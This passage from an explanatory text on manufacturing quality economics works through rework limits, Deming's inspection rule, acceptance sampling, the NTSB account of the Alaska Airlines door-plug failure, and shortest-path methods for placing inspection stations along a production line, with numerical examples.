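Two attempts are cheapest. A quicker way to find this is to compare the cost of one more attempt with its expected saving. An attempt costs 34, and a successful one saves the factory the cost of making a replacement, about 83. Another attempt is therefore worthwhile if its chance of success is above 34/83, or 41%. The second attempt is just above this threshold at 45%, and the third is well below it at 30%. If scrapping a unit also costs money, the factory should add that to the 83.

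A limit on rework attempts makes sense only if later attempts cost more or are less likely to succeed. If every attempt cost the same and succeeded 60% of the time, and the first was worth making, then so was the next, however many had failed. To set a limit, an engineer therefore needs a separate success rate for each attempt.

The table also shows that the exact rework limit matters little here. Allowing one rework instead of none saves 2.66 per good unit, and allowing a second saves only another 0.20. Most units never need rework, so even a poorly chosen limit affects few of them. The limit would matter much more on a line with the troublesome units described earlier, which might be reworked dozens of times without one.

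The use of rework varies with what a replacement costs. Hajji and colleagues mention dental prosthetics, which are made to order and so expensive to replace that technicians rework them until they fit. Glass and ceramic tile makers can't rework a faulty piece.

Hajji and colleagues also found that output and yield fell as the limit on attempts rose, and that a single attempt gave the best results. But their model assumes that the last permitted attempt always works, so with a limit of one, every reworked part is good, while with a limit of two, some parts become scrap after the first rework. Raising the limit reduced the raw material used in a given period, but only because the machine spent more time on rework and took in fewer parts, and the material used per good part rose.

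### Repeating only part of a segment

So far, every rejected unit has repeated its whole segment. If the factory can tell which stage caused the fault, it can send the unit back to that stage instead. The unit usually has to repeat the later stages too, since they worked on it while it was faulty, but not the earlier ones.

Raviv's extended model covers this case. In this model, the expected number of passes through a stage is one divided by the yield of the segment up to and including that stage. With one check at the end of the example line, the first stage processes 1.05 units per good unit, the third 1.17 and the sixth 1.36.

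| Rework starts at | One check, after stage 6 | Checks after stages 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning of the segment | 87.1 | 79.3 |
| The faulty stage | 77.5 | 75.9 |

These are costs per good unit. The saving is 9.6 with one long segment but only 3.4 with two short ones, because there is less good work to repeat. The formula slightly overstates the cost of starting at the faulty stage, because it lets stages that were already right fail again. For the long segment, a direct count gives 76.3 instead of the formula's 77.5.

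The saving from restarting at the faulty stage has to cover the cost of finding that stage, which may require a more detailed inspection. Repairs can also cost more than the original work. For each stage, Raviv includes a ratio of repair cost to original cost, which can be above or below 1. On the example line with one check, restarting at the faulty stage stops being cheaper once repeating a stage costs about 1.8 times as much as doing it the first time.

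Output changes less than cost does, because the last stage before the check has to be repeated whichever stage was at fault. If all the stages are equally fast, that stage becomes the bottleneck, and the line delivers only slightly more than before.

### Rework outside the normal route

All these calculations assume that a reworked unit is checked again. That may not happen if the rework disturbs a part that passed inspection earlier, as with the Alaska Airlines door plug described in the first section. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) explains why no check caught the missing bolts.

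Opening the plug to reach the five damaged rivets meant removing bolts that the supplier had installed. Boeing's procedures required a removal record for this, but investigators found no sign that anyone had created one. The record would have cancelled the earlier acceptance of the plug, listed the steps needed to restore it and specified who had to sign off each one. In the Markov chain, this would have returned the plug to a state that it could leave only through a check.

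The rivets, by contrast, had a record, and the checks on them worked. Boeing staff found the damage on 1 September 2023. On 6 September, a mechanic working for the supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, recorded that the rivets had been replaced, but Boeing's quality staff found that someone had only painted over them. Two days later Spirit declared the damage acceptable, and on 11 September Boeing rejected that too.

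The only door team member with experience opening plugs was on leave on 18 and 19 September, while the plug was open. Nobody from the door team was on duty when someone closed it. A photograph that employees shared at about 6:39 p.m. on 19 September shows the plug closed, with no bolts in the three visible positions.

The next day, a quality inspector gave final approval to the job that included the rivet repair. The inspector told the NTSB that this meant checking that all the rivet steps had been signed off, and did not involve looking at the aircraft. By then, wall panels covered the plug. Checking the paperwork could not have caught the missing bolts, because there was no paperwork for the plug.

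Staff had one other chance to find the fault. The aircraft had kept moving down the line while it waited for the repair, and staff had signed off most of an earlier inspection without marking which steps they would need to repeat around the plug. The NTSB concluded that repeating those steps, which included looking for open holes, might have revealed the missing bolts.

The missing record was part of a recurring problem. Boeing's instructions on when to create one ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases requiring a record. The company made substantive revisions to them 11 times between 2013 and 2023, but workers still sometimes removed parts without the required record. Few people had practice with door plugs. Between 2022 and September 2023, the factory had removal records for opening or removing a plug on only six aircraft, while building at least 30 a month.

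After the accident, Boeing revised the instructions, added training, and worked with Spirit on a design change that relies less on paperwork. Lanyards would keep the bolts hanging in view after a worker removed them, and two extra locking devices would hold the plug in place even without the bolts. Workers would have to engage those devices before they could fit the wall panels. When the NTSB published its findings in June 2025, the design still needed certification, and Boeing expected to start installing it in new aircraft in 2026.

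## Deciding whether a single check pays

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how many faulty units reach it and what each one would cost if it moved on to the next stage. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a simple rule for deciding whether to inspect in *Out of the Crisis* (1986).

### Deming's rule

Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one unit, k2 the cost of letting a faulty unit go on, and p the share of units that are faulty. Inspecting a unit costs k1. Leaving it uninspected costs k2 if it is faulty and nothing if it is good, which averages p × k2. Inspection is cheaper when

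p > k1/k2

When p is below this ratio, it is cheaper to inspect nothing.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists the rule's assumptions. The rule covers one kind of part at a time, and the factory tests the finished product. A faulty part always makes the product fail that test, and a good part never does. Spare parts are available at an average cost of k each. The factory has to replace a faulty part whenever it finds one, so inspecting costs k1 + p × k per part and not inspecting costs p × (k2 + k). The replacement cost, p × k, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice.

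In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. Testing wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 of them. In another example, a department store could check each transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so the store should have checked them all.

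At the end of the example line, 26.5% of units are faulty, and the break-even rate is 4/300, or 1.3%. The check clearly pays, but the rule overstates the saving. It implies a gain of 75.5 per unit (79.5 in avoided escapes, minus 4 for the check). The actual gain is 52.4, as cost falls from 139.5 to 87.1. The difference is the cost of rework, which the line pays only for units that the check rejects. The cost of replacement doesn't cancel out here, because the 300 for an escape doesn't include making another unit. Including that cost raises the break-even rate to 1.7%. The check would still pay if it cost 40 instead of 4.

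In 1985 Emmanuel Papadakis, who supervised inspection technology in a manufacturing department, compared the rule with several factory cases. Practice in these cases followed the rule, and inspecting every unit saved money where the rule called for it. A handful of chosen cases can't show how often factories in general make the right decision about inspection. Deming hoped that inspection would be temporary, and in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975) he recommended stable processes as a way to avoid paying for inspection and rework. But several of the processes Papadakis examined had not improved enough after a long time and needed full inspection indefinitely.

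### Why sampling is never cheapest under these assumptions

Inspecting some of the units looks like a sensible compromise. Suppose a factory inspects n units out of N. The total cost of inspection and undetected faults is

n × k1 + (N − n) × p × k2

Each additional inspection changes the total cost by the same amount, k1 − p × k2. If one inspection saves money, they all do, so the cheapest choice is always to inspect every unit or none. For 1,000 units on the example line, the total cost is about 139,500 with no inspection, 113,300 with half the units inspected and 87,100 with all of them inspected.

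Inspection errors don't change this result if they occur independently from unit to unit, because inspecting is still worth the same amount for every unit. They do raise the break-even rate. For example, a check that misses a tenth of faulty units at random prevents only 90% of the losses, so the rate rises from 1.33% to 1.48%.

In acceptance sampling, an inspector examines a random sample from a batch, or lot, and uses it to accept or reject the whole lot. When units are faulty independently and at a known rate, the sample provides no information about the other units. If it did, acceptance sampling could beat the all-or-none rule.

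The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* gives an example with lots of 50 units from a process that makes 4% of units faulty. The inspector examines five units and rejects the lot if any is faulty. This plan rejects 18.5% of lots, yet the accepted lots are still 3.6% faulty on average. The small improvement comes entirely from the five units the inspector found to be good. The other 45 are 4% faulty on average, as they would be in a rejected lot.

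### When sampling makes sense

Sampling is useful when faults are concentrated in a few batches. Suppose units arrive in batches of 100, and 98% of batches are perfect. In the other 2%, a machine was badly set and each unit has a 50% chance of being faulty. The average defect rate is 1%, so with k1 at 4 and k2 at 300 the rule is to inspect nothing. A better plan is to inspect five units from each batch, and the rest only if any of the five is faulty.

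| Plan | Average cost per batch |
|---|---|
| Inspect nothing | 300 |
| Inspect everything | 400 |
| Inspect five, then the rest if any is faulty | 36 |

Inspecting five units exposes a bad batch 31 times out of 32. This is a simple Bayesian sampling plan, which combines costs with prior knowledge of how quality varies. Satō (1977) discusses such plans in *Separated Effects of a Cost Function and a Prior Distribution*.

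Sampling also helps when the defect rate is unknown or may change. Deming's rule assumes a process in statistical control, where the defect rate varies only by chance around a stable average. Papadakis notes that it also assumes no batch made while the process was out of control reaches the check. SPC for Excel points out that even when the rule calls for no inspection, a factory therefore still has to inspect some units to confirm that the process is stable. These inspections are worth paying for because they can change the decision about later units.

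How well sampling detects a faulty lot depends much more on the number of units inspected than on the percentage of the lot. *Statistical Quality Control* compares plans in which 10% of each lot is inspected and the lot is accepted only if no faults are found. If 4% of units are faulty, 81% of 50-unit lots pass but fewer than 2% of 1,000-unit lots do, because the sample grows from five units to 100. A supplier with a 4% defect rate would have a strong reason to deliver in small lots.

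Very small samples give little protection, even against serious problems. Wheeler (2014), in *The Truth About Acceptance Sampling, Part 1*, describes a plant that made 72,000 pieces every half hour and inspected six of them, rejecting the whole lot if any of the six was faulty. If 5% of the pieces (3,600) were faulty, the plant would still accept the lot 73.5% of the time.

Very low defect rates make sampling even less informative. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, considers a supplier that has delivered a million units, three of them faulty, and now delivers 1,000 a day. Without inspection, a day's delivery has a 99.6% chance of being free of faults. Inspecting 260 units and finding no fault raises this to 99.7%, and inspecting 760 raises it to 99.9%. Baudin recommends accepting deliveries from such a supplier without inspection. A faulty unit is strong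 evidence that something has changed, and if one turns up, the customer should inspect everything until the supplier has fixed the problem.

The all-or-none result can also fail if costs don't add up unit by unit. Suppose an inspector already on the payroll can check 400 units a day at an extra cost of 1 each, and further inspections need overtime at 6 each. If an uninspected unit costs 3 on average, the factory should inspect only 400 a day. Destructive tests are a more extreme case. NIST explains that the US military used acceptance sampling for bullets during the Second World War because testing every bullet would have left none to ship.

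### Estimating the cost of letting a fault through

The cost of inspection is usually easy to find, but k2 is harder to estimate. Inside the factory, it includes the work that later stages put into a faulty unit, as well as dismantling, repair, retesting and delay. After delivery, it can include returns, warranty claims, injuries and lost customers. An engineer can estimate k2 by listing the places where a fault might be found, multiplying the cost at each by the probability of finding it there, and adding the results. Component News, a newsletter about electronic components, used a worksheet like this to compare the costs of plant and field repairs with the cost of testing every component.

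The example line's figure of 300 might break down as follows.

| What happens to an escape | Probability | Cost | Contribution to k2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer finds the fault on arrival and returns the unit | 70% | 100 | 70 |
| The unit fails in use and needs a warranty repair | 29% | 500 | 145 |
| The fault causes injury or serious damage | 1% | 8,500 | 85 |

Rare harm makes up more than a quarter of the total here, and its probability is the hardest to estimate. If that probability were 2% instead of 1%, with warranty failures at 28%, k2 would be 380. The cost of damage to a company's reputation is even harder to estimate, and Baudin thinks it dominates the cost of accepting a faulty part.

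The engineer can often decide without an exact figure for k2, if confident that the true cost is well above or below the break-even value, k1/p. For the television maker, that value is $0.30/0.00015, or $2,000, so testing the circuits would not pay unless a bad one cost 67 times as much as the $30 repair. On the example line, with rework included, the final check pays if an escape costs more than about 102. Deming made exceptions for parts critical to safety, which a factory should inspect anyway, and for new or changed parts, whose defect rate nobody knows yet.

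The cost of letting a fault through also depends on whether a later check will catch it. Suppose the example line already has a perfect check at the end, and its owner is considering another after stage 3. A fault that passes stage 3 can no longer reach the customer. It wastes the next three stages and the final check, which cost 34 in total, so k2 is 34 instead of 300. The break-even rate rises to 12%, slightly below the 14% of units that are faulty at that point. The earlier check also means that units failing later need not go back to stage 1, a benefit this calculation leaves out.

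### The rule of ten

Many engineers believe that a fault costs ten times more to deal with at each later stage of manufacturing. If so, k2 grows so quickly that early checks nearly always pay. *Testing Methods*, a chapter on electronics testing, calls this an accepted aphorism of the test industry. It cites a study by Agilent Technologies, a maker of test equipment, that put the multiplier closer to six, but adds that ten may be too low for faults that reach the field. In the 1997 circuit-board estimate in the first section, the second increase is also less than tenfold, at fivefold.

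The exact multiplier makes a large difference over several steps. A fault that costs 1 at the first step would cost 1,000 three steps later with a multiplier of ten, and 216 with a multiplier of six. By any of these figures, costs rise steeply in electronics, because faults become physically harder to repair at later steps. Wet solder paste wipes off, but replacing a soldered component means heating the board, and replacing a board means opening the product.

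Software engineers hold a similar belief, but the evidence for it is weaker. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for it to Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) or related work. Boehm used data from large systems of the 1970s. One of the book's charts shows repair costs rising a hundredfold before delivery on large projects, but less steeply on small ones. A later article listed nine sources as studies of the effect, but four were fictitious examples and only Boehm's used actual project data.

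Menzies and colleagues then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers recorded where each defect arose, where they removed it and how long they worked. The researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it found, so the time per defect includes the time spent looking.

| Where the defect arose | Median time if removed early | Median time if removed late |
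|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (unit test) |
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 24 minutes (system test) |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 13 minutes (system test) |
| Code | 10 minutes (code review) | 13 minutes (system test) |

The threefold rise for planning defects was the largest and the only one that passed the study's statistical tests. Those tests ignored small effects, so they don't rule out a modest increase. Code defects took 20% to 60% longer to resolve in every kind of testing than in code review, but the study found no tenfold rise at each step.

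The projects may not be typical. All of them used the Team Software Process, which requires personal reviews and peer inspections, and developers removed 44% of defects before coding began. The worst early mistakes may therefore have been removed before they became expensive to fix. Most projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and the data stop at delivery. For faults found after delivery, the study cites participants from Toshiba and IBM, who reported that fixing them in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much, respectively, as fixing faults early, but nobody has published the underlying data.

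### Early checks when repair costs stay flat

Early checks lose much of their value if a fault costs the same to repair wherever the factory finds it. On the example line, which already had a perfect check at the end, a check after stage 3 would then cost 4 per unit and save nothing. The final check would still pay, because escapes would still cost 300.

About 14.3% of units are faulty after stage 3, so the early check spends 4/0.143, or about 28, for every faulty unit it finds. It pays only if repairing a fault late would cost over 28 more than repairing it early. A tenfold increase in repair cost from 1 to 10 is too small, but an increase from 60 to 90 is enough. An engineer therefore needs to know the difference in repair cost, in money or hours, not just the ratio.

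Removing a software defect earlier doesn't save the full 13 minutes, because much of that time goes into system tests that a team normally runs whether or not it expects to find defects. For design and code defects, the labour saved before delivery is probably too small by itself to justify an extra review.

An early check can still pay because the final check may miss faults. If the final check missed a tenth of them, each faulty unit that got past stage 3 would have a 10% chance of becoming an escape and costing 300. That averages 30 per faulty unit, just over the early check's cost of 28 per faulty unit found.

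## Choosing where along the line to inspect

The value of a check depends on which other checks the line has. With no checks, the example line costs 139.5 per unit delivered, and adding one after stage 3 cuts that to 112.4, saving 27. If the line already has a check at the end, adding the stage 3 check saves only 7.8. If it already has checks after stages 2, 4 and 6, adding the stage 3 check raises the cost by 2.9, because only one stage's faults are left to find.

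The rule for a single check would give a saving of only about 0.85 instead of 7.8, mainly because it leaves out units that are good at stage 3 but develop a fault later. With the extra check, those units go back to stage 4 instead of stage 1.

An engineer therefore has to compare whole plans, a task known as the inspection allocation problem. Each of the six places on the example line either has a check or doesn't, so there are 64 plans. A line with twenty stages has more than a million. Shetwan and colleagues estimated that their program would need 180 hours to try every plan for a line of that length.

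### From dynamic programming to the shortest path

In 1964, Lindsay and Bishop proved that when costs are proportional to the number of units, the cheapest plan inspects either every unit or none at each point on the line. This extends the all-or-none result for a single check to a line with many checks, and it reduces the problem to choosing where to inspect. They found the best set of points by dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and uses the answers to solve larger ones.

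The method works because every unit that leaves a perfect check is good, so the cost of the remaining stages doesn't depend on where the earlier checks were. If the best plan for six stages has a check after stage 3, it must begin with the best plan for the first three.

*Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (White, 1969) treats the problem as finding the shortest route on a map. The map has a point for the start of the line and one after each stage. An arrow from one point to a later one represents a segment, and its length is the segment's cost. Every route from the start of the line to the end is an inspection plan, so the shortest route is the cheapest plan.

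White assumed that the factory discards faulty units, replaces them, or repairs them where it finds them. Raviv adapted the method to lines that send faulty units back through the same machines. In this version, the length of an arrow, or arc, is the segment's cost per good unit, which is again the sum of its stage and check costs divided by its yield.

A final segment without a check needs a different formula because each unit passes through it only once. Its expected cost per unit is the sum of its stage costs plus the probability of a fault times the cost of an escape.

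The stages of the example line are identical, so the cost of a segment depends only on its length.

| Stages in the segment | Cost with a check at the end | Cost as an unchecked final segment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 26.6 | 49.3 |
| 3 | 39.7 | 72.8 |
| 4 | 54.0 | 95.6 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 117.9 |
| 6 | 87.1 | 139.5 |

The engineer now works along the line, finding the cheapest way to get a good unit past a check after each stage. For stage 4, the options are no earlier check, at a cost of 54.0, or a last earlier check after stage 1 (14.7 + 39.7 = 54.4), stage 2 (26.6 + 26.6 = 53.2) or stage 3 (39.7 + 14.7 = 54.4). The engineer records the lowest cost, 53.2, and the location of its earlier check, after stage 2.

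| Check after stage | Lowest cost up to this check | Last earlier check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.7 | None |
| 2 | 26.6 | None |
| 3 | 39.7 | None |
| 4 | 53.2 | After stage 2 |
| 5 | 66.2 | After stage 2 or 3 |
| 6 | 79.3 | After stage 3 |

Leaving the last segment unchecked would cost at least 91, so the best plan ends with a check after stage 6. Reading the table backwards shows that the only other check comes after stage 3. Checking after every second stage would cost 79.8, and checking after every stage would cost 88.4.

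The calculation needs 27 segment costs for six stages and 230 for twenty. The number of segments grows roughly with the square of the number of stages, while the number of plans doubles with each added stage.

If the factory has only a few inspectors, White's second model finds the best plan for a limited number of checks. It does the same calculation but keeps a separate record for each number of checks used so far. The best plan for the example line costs 87.1 with one check, 79.3 with two, 79.8 with three and 82.7 with four.

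All this assumes perfect checks. If a check can pass a faulty unit, the cost of the next segment depends on how many faulty units enter it, so one number for each point on the line is not enough. Eppen and Hurst (1974), in *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process*, used dynamic programming to show that, in this case, the lowest expected cost at each stage follows a concave curve made of straight pieces. Usually the factory should inspect in one range of conditions and not in the other, but they found exceptions.

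### Costly and fault-prone stages

Suppose stage 4 costs 60 instead of 10. The best plan now has checks after stages 3, 4 and 6 and costs 133.6 per good unit. Keeping the old plan, with checks after stages 3 and 6, would cost 137.6.

The check after stage 3 keeps the line from spending 60 on units that are already faulty. With the check after stage 4, a fault at stage 5 or 6 doesn't force the line to repeat the expensive work. The line performs stage 4 an average of 1.05 times per good unit with both checks, compared with 1.17 times without the check after stage 4.

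The best plan changes gradually as stage 4 becomes more expensive. Checks after stages 3 and 6 remain best until stage 4 costs about 18. Between 18 and 32, checking after stages 2, 4 and 6 is cheapest. Giving stage 4 its own segment is worthwhile only above 32.

If the factory scraps faulty units, the answer is different, but the shortest-path method still works because the number of good units left after each stage is the same wherever the checks are. The cost of a segment is the number of good units entering it times the sum of its stage and check costs. Dividing the total cost by the number of good units that finish gives the cost per good unit.

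The next table gives the best plans for both cases and for a third, in which stage 4 costs the usual 10 but has a first-pass yield of only 70%.

| Stage 4 | Best checks with rework | Cost | Best checks with scrap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | After 3 and 6 | 79.3 | After 3 and 6 | 85.9 |
| Costs 60 | After 3, 4 and 6 | 133.6 | After 3 and 6 | 144.2 |
| Yield of 70% | After 3, 4 and 6 | 86.2 | After 4 and 6 | 107.8 |

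When faulty units become scrap, a check directly after the expensive stage isn't worth its cost. A fault at stage 5 or 6 scraps the unit and wastes the 60 already spent on it, whether or not the unit passed a check after stage 4. The check could save only the work of stages 5 and 6 on units that failed at stage 4.

### Testing the rules of thumb

Quality engineers often place checks by rule of thumb. Common advice is to inspect before a stage that is expensive, can't be undone, or hides earlier work, and after a stage that often goes wrong.

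The advice to inspect before expensive stages and after fault-prone ones fits the scrap case exactly. Scrapping a unit loses all the work already done on it, so a check can save only the work still to come.

With rework, a line that ends with a check would cost the same if its stages ran in reverse and the checks moved with them, because the cost of a segment depends on which stages it contains and not on their order. It helps to put the expensive or fault-prone stage in a short segment. If stage 4 has a yield of 70% and the factory can afford only two checks, placing them after stages 3 and 6 costs 93.5. Following the rule by placing them after stages 4 and 6 costs 99.9, because every failure at stage 4 then sends a unit through four stages again instead of three.

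Once a unit has passed through a stage that can't be undone, such as firing a ceramic glaze, earlier faults can no longer be reworked and the unit must be scrapped. Suppose each unit in the example line starts as material worth 50, and a unit found faulty after stage 4 is worthless. With only a final check, a good unit costs 155.1, including material. Adding a check after stage 3 reduces this to 144.2, because the factory can still rework faults from the first three stages and keep the material. Any other position for the extra check results in a higher cost, so the rule holds here.

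A stage that hides earlier work limits where a check can go. Raviv gives the example of a circuit board that is impractical to inspect once it is inside a laptop. The method therefore removes every segment that contains both the hidden work and the stage that hides it. If stage 3 of the example line covered the work of stage 2, the best remaining plan would have checks after stages 2, 4 and 6, and it would cost only 0.5 more than the unrestricted best. If stage 5 covered that work instead, the usual check after stage 3 would be early enough. The rule to inspect immediately before the concealing stage is therefore stricter than necessary.

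In *Location of Quality Inspection Stations* (1984), Peters and Williams tested five rules of thumb experimentally. Each rule is supposed to work under a certain condition, but for several rules they found no link between that condition and how well the rule performed. Constraints on the production process also affected the results. In simulations by Saxena and others, described by Shetwan and colleagues, inspection time was the most important factor in choosing a rule.

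A check that covers several stages often consists of several tests, and a proven rule gives the cheapest order for them. *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning* (Trippi, 1968), a master's thesis supervised by White, considers an inspector who stops testing a unit at the first fault that can't be repaired. The inspector should divide each test's cost by its probability of finding such a fault, then run the tests from the lowest ratio to the highest. Suppose one test costs 1 and fails 2% of units, and another costs 3 and fails 10%. The ratios are 50 and 30, so the more expensive test should come first. The average cost per unit is then 3 + 0.90 × 1 = 3.90, compared with 1 + 0.98 × 3 = 3.94 in the other order.

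### How much the exact plan matters

Trippi also calculated the cost of different plans for an imaginary line of 48 identical stages. Each stage costs $0.20, leaves 2% of units with a fault that can't be repaired, and leaves another 5% with a fault that costs $2 to repair. An escape costs $20.

| Number of checks | Quality cost per 1,000 units |
|---|---|
| 0 | $19,386 |
| 1 | $4,548 |
| 2 | $3,775 |
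| 3 | $3,620 |
| 4 | $3,580 |
| 5 | $3,580 |
| 6 | $3,599 |
| 8 | $3,662 |
| 10 | $3,740 |

Four checks are cheapest, by 29 cents. Using eight adds 2% to the cost, while using two adds 5%. On the example line, where two checks are best, doubling the number also adds less than halving it (4% against 10%). An engineer who isn't sure how many checks to install on lines like these should lean towards more, though Trippi warned that other cost figures might reverse this.

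The exact positions mattered even less. Trippi tried four ways of spreading six checks roughly evenly along the line, and their costs differed by less than 0.1%.

That result depends on the stages being alike. When Trippi let the cost of a stage rise steadily along the line, from $0.15 to $2.50, the best plan had 18 checks instead of four. The checks were three or four stages apart near the beginning and two apart near the end. The best plan with only three checks cost nearly twice as much.

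The best number of checks can also change abruptly as the fixed cost of an inspection station rises. Trippi added this cost to a model of a ten-stage line and raised it in steps. At $15 per batch, the best plan had a check after every stage. At $20 it had only five, and these stayed in the plan until the cost passed $50. A rough estimate of the fixed cost is therefore usually good enough, unless it falls near one of these jumps (here at about $17).

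Errors in the estimated yields often do little harm either. If the stages of the example line really had yields of 98%, checks after stages 3 and 6 would still be as good as any other plan. If the yields were 90%, that plan would cost 93.3, compared with 88.9 for checks after every second stage. The wrong plan would add 5% to the cost, far less than the lower yields would add under any plan.

### Choosing checks and output together

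Shorter segments let the line deliver more good units, so the plan with the lowest cost per unit is not always the most profitable. A factory that can sell everything it makes may gain from an extra check that slightly raises the cost of each unit.

Raviv's full method chooses the plan and the output rate together. If each unit earns a profit, the factory should run a given plan as fast as it can, so at least one station will be working at full capacity. Each segment has its own maximum rate, so the best output must equal one of these maximum rates. The algorithm takes them in turn:

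1. Choose a possible output rate and remove every segment that can't keep up with it.
2. Find the shortest path through the remaining segments, which gives the cheapest plan at that rate.
3. Multiply the profit per unit by the output rate, and keep the plan with the highest result.

On the example line, suppose each stage can process 100 units an hour, the checks can keep up, and a unit sells for 100.

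| Good units per hour | Longest segment allowed | Cheapest plan | Cost per unit | Profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.0 | 1 stage | After every stage | 88.4 | 1,100 |
| 90.3 | 2 stages | After 2, 4 and 6 | 79.8 | 1,825 |
| 85.7 | 3 stages | After 3 and 6 | 79.3 | 1,774 |

Slower rates allow longer segments but don't change the cheapest plan, so slowing down brings no gain. The best plan is now to check after every second stage. The plan with two checks would be more profitable at a selling price below about 89, and checking after every stage would be more profitable above about 253.

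Raviv tested the method on 44 problems with 1,000 machines each. Most had about half a million possible output rates, but simple limits on the achievable profit ruled out the great majority without a shortest-path calculation. The hardest problem took 39 minutes on an ordinary workstation.

In further experiments on four lines of 100 machines, the best plan had fewer checks as the machines became more reliable. Small changes in reliability moved few of the checks, and on one line some positions had a check at every success rate from 90% to 99.5%. Profit, though, rose steeply with reliability, and even the best set of checks made up for only part of the loss from unreliable machines.

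Fewer checks were worthwhile when machines were slower, because an inspection station has a fixed hourly cost and a slower line spreads it over fewer units. On the example line, a station with a fixed cost of 100 an hour adds 2 to the cost of each unit when the line makes 50 units an hour, and 10 when it makes 10 units an hour. At the slower rate, the check after stage 3 would no longer be worthwhile, since it saves only 7.8.

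Slower inspection had opposite effects on different lines. On two of them, inspection time grew with the number of stages covered, and Raviv found that the best plan added stations as inspection slowed, until there was a check after every machine. Suppose inspecting the work of one stage takes 15 seconds on the example line. A check covering three stages can then handle 80 units an hour and pass 68.6 of them, which makes it the bottleneck. A check covering two stages can handle 120 an hour, so the line can deliver the full 90.3.

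On the other two lines, an inspection took the same time however many stages it covered, so adding inspection stations didn't shorten each inspection. Once inspections became bottlenecks, the best number of stations began to fall. Before adding or removing stations on a line held up by inspection, an engineer therefore needs to know whether inspecting half as many stages would take half as long.

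The effect of higher inspection costs also depended on the line. On the line Raviv used for most of the examples, the cost of each inspection was proportional to the length of the segment it covered. Raising inspection costs there didn't change the best plan as long as the line still made a profit, because a plan with fewer checks would have required more work at each. On a line where every check cost the same, higher inspection costs gradually reduced the number of checks.

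### What the models leave out

The literature on inspection allocation is large, but most of it makes the same simplifications. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) classified 58 papers published over four decades. Most treat a unit as either good or bad and assume that the customer notices every fault. In 47 of the 58, the defect rates are known constants, and in 32 the inspectors never make mistakes.

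Only six papers consider how strict a check should be, and the others take its accuracy as given. Strictness matters when a unit passes or fails according to a measurement. A tighter limit catches more faulty units but rejects more good ones, so the best limit and the best place to inspect depend on each other.

Many models also ignore the extra load that checks and repairs place on the line. *Optimal inspection effort and scheduling for a manufacturing process with repair* (1995) criticises traditional models for this and includes the load explicitly. Raviv accounts for it through capacity limits.

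Mandroli and colleagues point out that inspecting during production makes it easier to trace a fault to its source than inspecting only finished products. Yet only three of the 58 papers include the cost of finding and removing the causes of defects. A model that omits these effects leaves out the value of early checks in preventing future faults, so it may recommend too few early checks.

Shetwan and colleagues found that most of the analytical models they reviewed were also too small for practical use, with only three to five workstations. Dynamic programming was the most common method in both surveys. Many of the other papers used approximate searches such as genetic algorithms, which repeatedly combine and alter promising plans. These searches can help when errors or branching lines rule out the simple shortest-path method, but they don't guarantee the best plan.

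The hardest part in practice may be finding the defect probability of each stage. Trippi warned in 1968 that few factories would know these probabilities unless they had kept repair records. A special study to measure them could also distort the results, because people may work differently when someone is watching.

Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, ran into this problem at Hewlett-Packard, which tested its circuit boards electrically after assembly, then tested how they functioned, then tested the complete system. They collected large amounts of data but couldn't estimate the model's inputs well enough to find the optimal plan, so they worked out an approximate one, and the factory applied parts of it. Their limited results suggested that this plan was easily better than the factory's previous inspection policy.

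## Allowing for inspectors who make mistakes

The example has so far assumed that the line's checks make no mistakes. Suppose instead that each check misses 20% of faulty units and rejects 5% of good ones. The line has a check after every stage, and each check covers only that stage's work, so a fault that gets past its check stays in the unit until the unit reaches the customer.

### The faults that get past a check

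Let e be the probability that the stage goes wrong, m the miss rate and f the false reject rate. The check accepts a faulty unit with probability e × m and a good one with probability (1 − e) × (1 − f). The sum of the two is the total acceptance rate, so the faulty share of accepted units is

e × m ÷ [e × m + (1 − e) × (1 − f)]

On the example line, the two terms are 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The check accepts 91.25% of units, and 1.1% of those are faulty, compared with 5% before the check. After six stages, 6.4% of finished units have at least one fault.

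Rejected units repeat the stage and the check, so each stage costs 14/0.9125, or 15.3, and the line costs 92 per unit. Escapes cost 300 each, which adds 19 per unit, for a total of 111. With perfect checks after every stage, the total was 88.4.

More than half of the rejected units are good. Out of 1,000 units, a check rejects 40 faulty ones and about 48 good ones, because good units outnumber faulty ones by 19 to 1. If a factory counted every rejection as a first-pass failure, it would record a first-pass yield of 91.25% at each stage and a rolled throughput yield of 57.7%, when the true figures are 95% and 73.5%.

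### Adding a second check

Suppose two inspectors check every unit after each stage, and a unit moves on only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of faulty units. They also reject more good units than one inspector would, because a good unit has to pass both checks.

| | One check per stage | Two checks per stage |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty units missed at each stage | 20% | 4% |
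| Good units rejected at each stage | 5% | 9.75% |
| Finished units that are faulty | 6.4% | 1.4% |
| Cost per unit, without escapes | 92 | 126 |
| Cost per unit, with escapes at 300 | 111 | 130 |

The second check adds about 34 to the cost of each unit and prevents five escapes per 100 units. It is therefore worth adding only if an escape costs more than about 670. If the second check skips units that the first has already rejected, this threshold falls to about 620.

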